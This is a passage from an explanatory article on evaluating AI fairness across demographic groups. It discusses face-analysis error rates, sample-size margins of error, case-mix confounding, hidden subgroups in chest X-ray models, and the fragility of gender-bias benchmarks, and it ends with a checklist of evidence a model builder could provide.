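| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Grouping the results by skin tone or gender alone would have hidden part of this gap. Face++, for example, misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women but almost no darker-skinned men.

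All three companies improved within about a year. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women in the repeat test. The contrast suggests that public testing prompted the improvements. But the repeat test used the same portraits, so it doesn't measure how well the new versions worked on ordinary snapshots.

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a test of face recognition, which is a different task from guessing gender. The test covered 189 algorithms and more than 18 million photographs. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false matches between different people were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Several algorithms developed in Asia showed no such excess for Asian faces, which is consistent with training data being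 part of the cause. The algorithms have changed since, so these ratios don't describe current products.

A hundredfold difference in false-match rates between groups can be harmless or serious, depending on the use. Suppose the rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another. A stranger who picks up someone's phone will rarely unlock it, whichever group the owner belongs to. But if the police compare a suspect's photograph with 10,000 other people from the suspect's own group, they should expect an average of 0.1 false matches for the first group and 10 for the second.

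### How many people a test needs

If a model answers a fraction p of n test cases correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model is 90% accurate on a group, testing it on 30 images from that group gives a margin of error of 11 percentage points either way. With 100 images the margin is 6 points, and with 1,000 it is 2. The difference in accuracy between two groups is less certain than either group's accuracy alone, with a margin of 15 points when each group has 30 images.

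The clinic therefore needs a lot of data to check its five-point promise. Only cancers count towards a detection rate. If the true detection rate is 90% in both groups, the clinic needs about 277 cancers from each group to reduce the margin of error on the difference to five points. If one in five biopsied lesions is cancerous, that means nearly 1,400 biopsied lesions per group. If the true difference is two points, the clinic needs about 770 cancers per group to be confident that the difference is under five points.

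Results from small groups are especially misleading when there are many groups. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for every group, and a tester has 30 images from each of 20 groups. There is a 78% chance that at least one group will score 80% or less. In that case, a tester who reports only the worst group will report a problem that doesn't exist. A real ten-point gap can also go undetected in a sample of 30.

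*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found such uncertainty in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.97 for Hispanic patients, 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. Of the differences the team reports testing, only the one between White and Black patients was statistically significant. Scarce data doesn't explain the lower score for Black patients well, since they made up 9% of the data, compared with 3% for Hispanic patients and 2% for Asian patients.

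Testers should also count people instead of images. Ibrahim's smaller test set had 16,761 images but only 187 patients, or about 90 images each. Images of one chest resemble each other, so the formula above gives far too narrow a margin if n is the number of images. For groups with few real test images, Ibrahim and colleagues propose adding synthetic ones. In their smaller groups, synthetic images estimated the classifier's score more accurately than the small real test set did, but in larger groups they were less accurate. The large real set used as the standard again included images from the generator's training data, so the method should be tested against images the generator wasn't trained on before anyone relies on it. Real photographs of consenting people, like Sony's, are a safer addition.

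### When a fair model has unequal scores

Comparing accuracy between groups can mislead, even in a test with millions of people, because one group may have more hard cases. Suppose the best possible classifier is right about 98% of clear lesions and 70% of borderline ones, whatever the patient's skin tone. If 90% of lesions are clear in one group and 60% are clear in the other, its accuracy will be 95.2% in the first group and 86.8% in the second, even though it is equally accurate for both groups on each type of lesion. The easiest way to equalize the two figures would be to make the classifier worse for the first group.

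Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show more generally that when groups differ in their mix of cases or outcomes, the best available predictions don't generally produce equal accuracy or equal error rates. They recommend adding a controlled comparison, in which the tester weights everyone in the test set so that their mix of cases matches one group's, then computes the weighted accuracy. The mix can't explain any difference between that figure and the group's own accuracy. In the example, the weighted accuracy for the second group would be 86.8%, the same as its own accuracy, so the mix would explain the whole gap.

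The right variable to match on depends on why the groups differ. If people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome in every group, the tester should match on those features. If the groups differ only in how common the disease is, and sick patients look alike across groups, the tester should match on the diagnosis instead, provided the model doesn't use group membership. In other situations, neither kind of matching is enough. Pfohl's team tried the method on US census survey data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in people's recorded features explained much of the gap between groups in how well models predicted income, but much less of the gap in how well they predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

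A controlled comparison can also hide real faults. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly fitted model can pass, because it may be equally bad for everyone with the same features. If lesions look borderline on dark skin because the clinic's camera is poorly suited to it, comparing only lesions that look equally borderline will hide a fault that the clinic ought to fix. Neither kind of comparison can detect a biased label without outside information, as the software that predicted medical costs showed. A model is therefore worth investigating even when its scores are equal across groups.

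### Groups nobody had listed

Testers can only compare groups that someone has recorded. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for unrecorded groups in 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, then used a clustering program to sort the images into 15 groups based on the model's predictions and CLIP's description of each image. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray.

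The wider range comes partly from the method. Because the program sorted images by the model's own predictions, one group consisted almost entirely of images the model had called positive. In that group, the model therefore detected nearly all the enlarged hearts (98%) and cleared almost none of the healthy ones (2%). The 61% figure also comes from this group, and it reflects how often the model's positive answers are right more than how well the model works for any kind of patient.

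Other groups were more informative. One with 76% accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers, a category missing from the original list of groups. In another, associated with heavier men, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts. Some groups did not match any recorded fact, so a doctor would have to look through the images for a common feature.

Bissoto and colleagues then used the pacemaker group's labels to retrain the model with group DRO. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for sick and healthy patients, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. The pacemaker annotations covered only 200 test images, too few to rule out that the gain was due to chance. The method is already useful for finding problems, but it has not yet been shown to fix them.

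### Clues in the test pictures

In test sets too, women and men tend to appear with different objects and backgrounds, as earlier studies of COCO found. A test for gender bias may therefore partly measure how a model responds to things like handbags and sports fields. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (ICCV, a computer vision conference, 2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues altered such details in four widely used test sets without changing the people.

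One of their measures was how much more often a model answered "yes" for men than for women to questions such as "Can this person become a teacher?" Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the model LLaVA-OneVision's score by 20% on average. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 166% on one test set. Changes in brightness, which is barely related to gender in most of these pictures, usually moved the scores by less than 10%. Hiding objects moved another model, Qwen2-VL, from least biased to second most biased.

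These percentages are relative to the original score, so a very large percentage change can start from a very small bias. The changes in ranking matter more, because buyers use rankings to choose between models. Hirota and colleagues think removing all such clues from a test set is infeasible, and they advise testers to publish each bias score with the amount it moves when irrelevant details change. In their example, a score of 0.05 that moves by 10% is more trustworthy than one of 0.03 that moves by 50%. The first score is more stable, but the second would still be no higher than 0.045 after a 50% change.

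### What a builder should be able to show

Roller and colleagues want medical models to come with something like the leaflet in a box of medicine, listing results for each group and warning where data was scarce. Someone judging a model, in medicine or elsewhere, could reasonably ask its builder for the following:

- The people and uses the model is meant for, and each group's share of the training data beside the chosen reference distribution.
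- Where the labels came from, and a check of them against a second measure of the same thing.
- Each group's rate of every important kind of error, with the margin of error and the number of different people tested.
- The same figures for a model trained in the ordinary way, so that the judge can see what a remedy gained and which groups paid for it.
- Test results on real people whose data played no part in training the model or any generator that supplied synthetic examples.
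- An explanation of each remaining gap, including a comparison of similar cases and the assumptions behind it.
- The results of a search for unlisted groups, and of changing details that should not affect the answer.
- The groups for which the test was too small to say anything.
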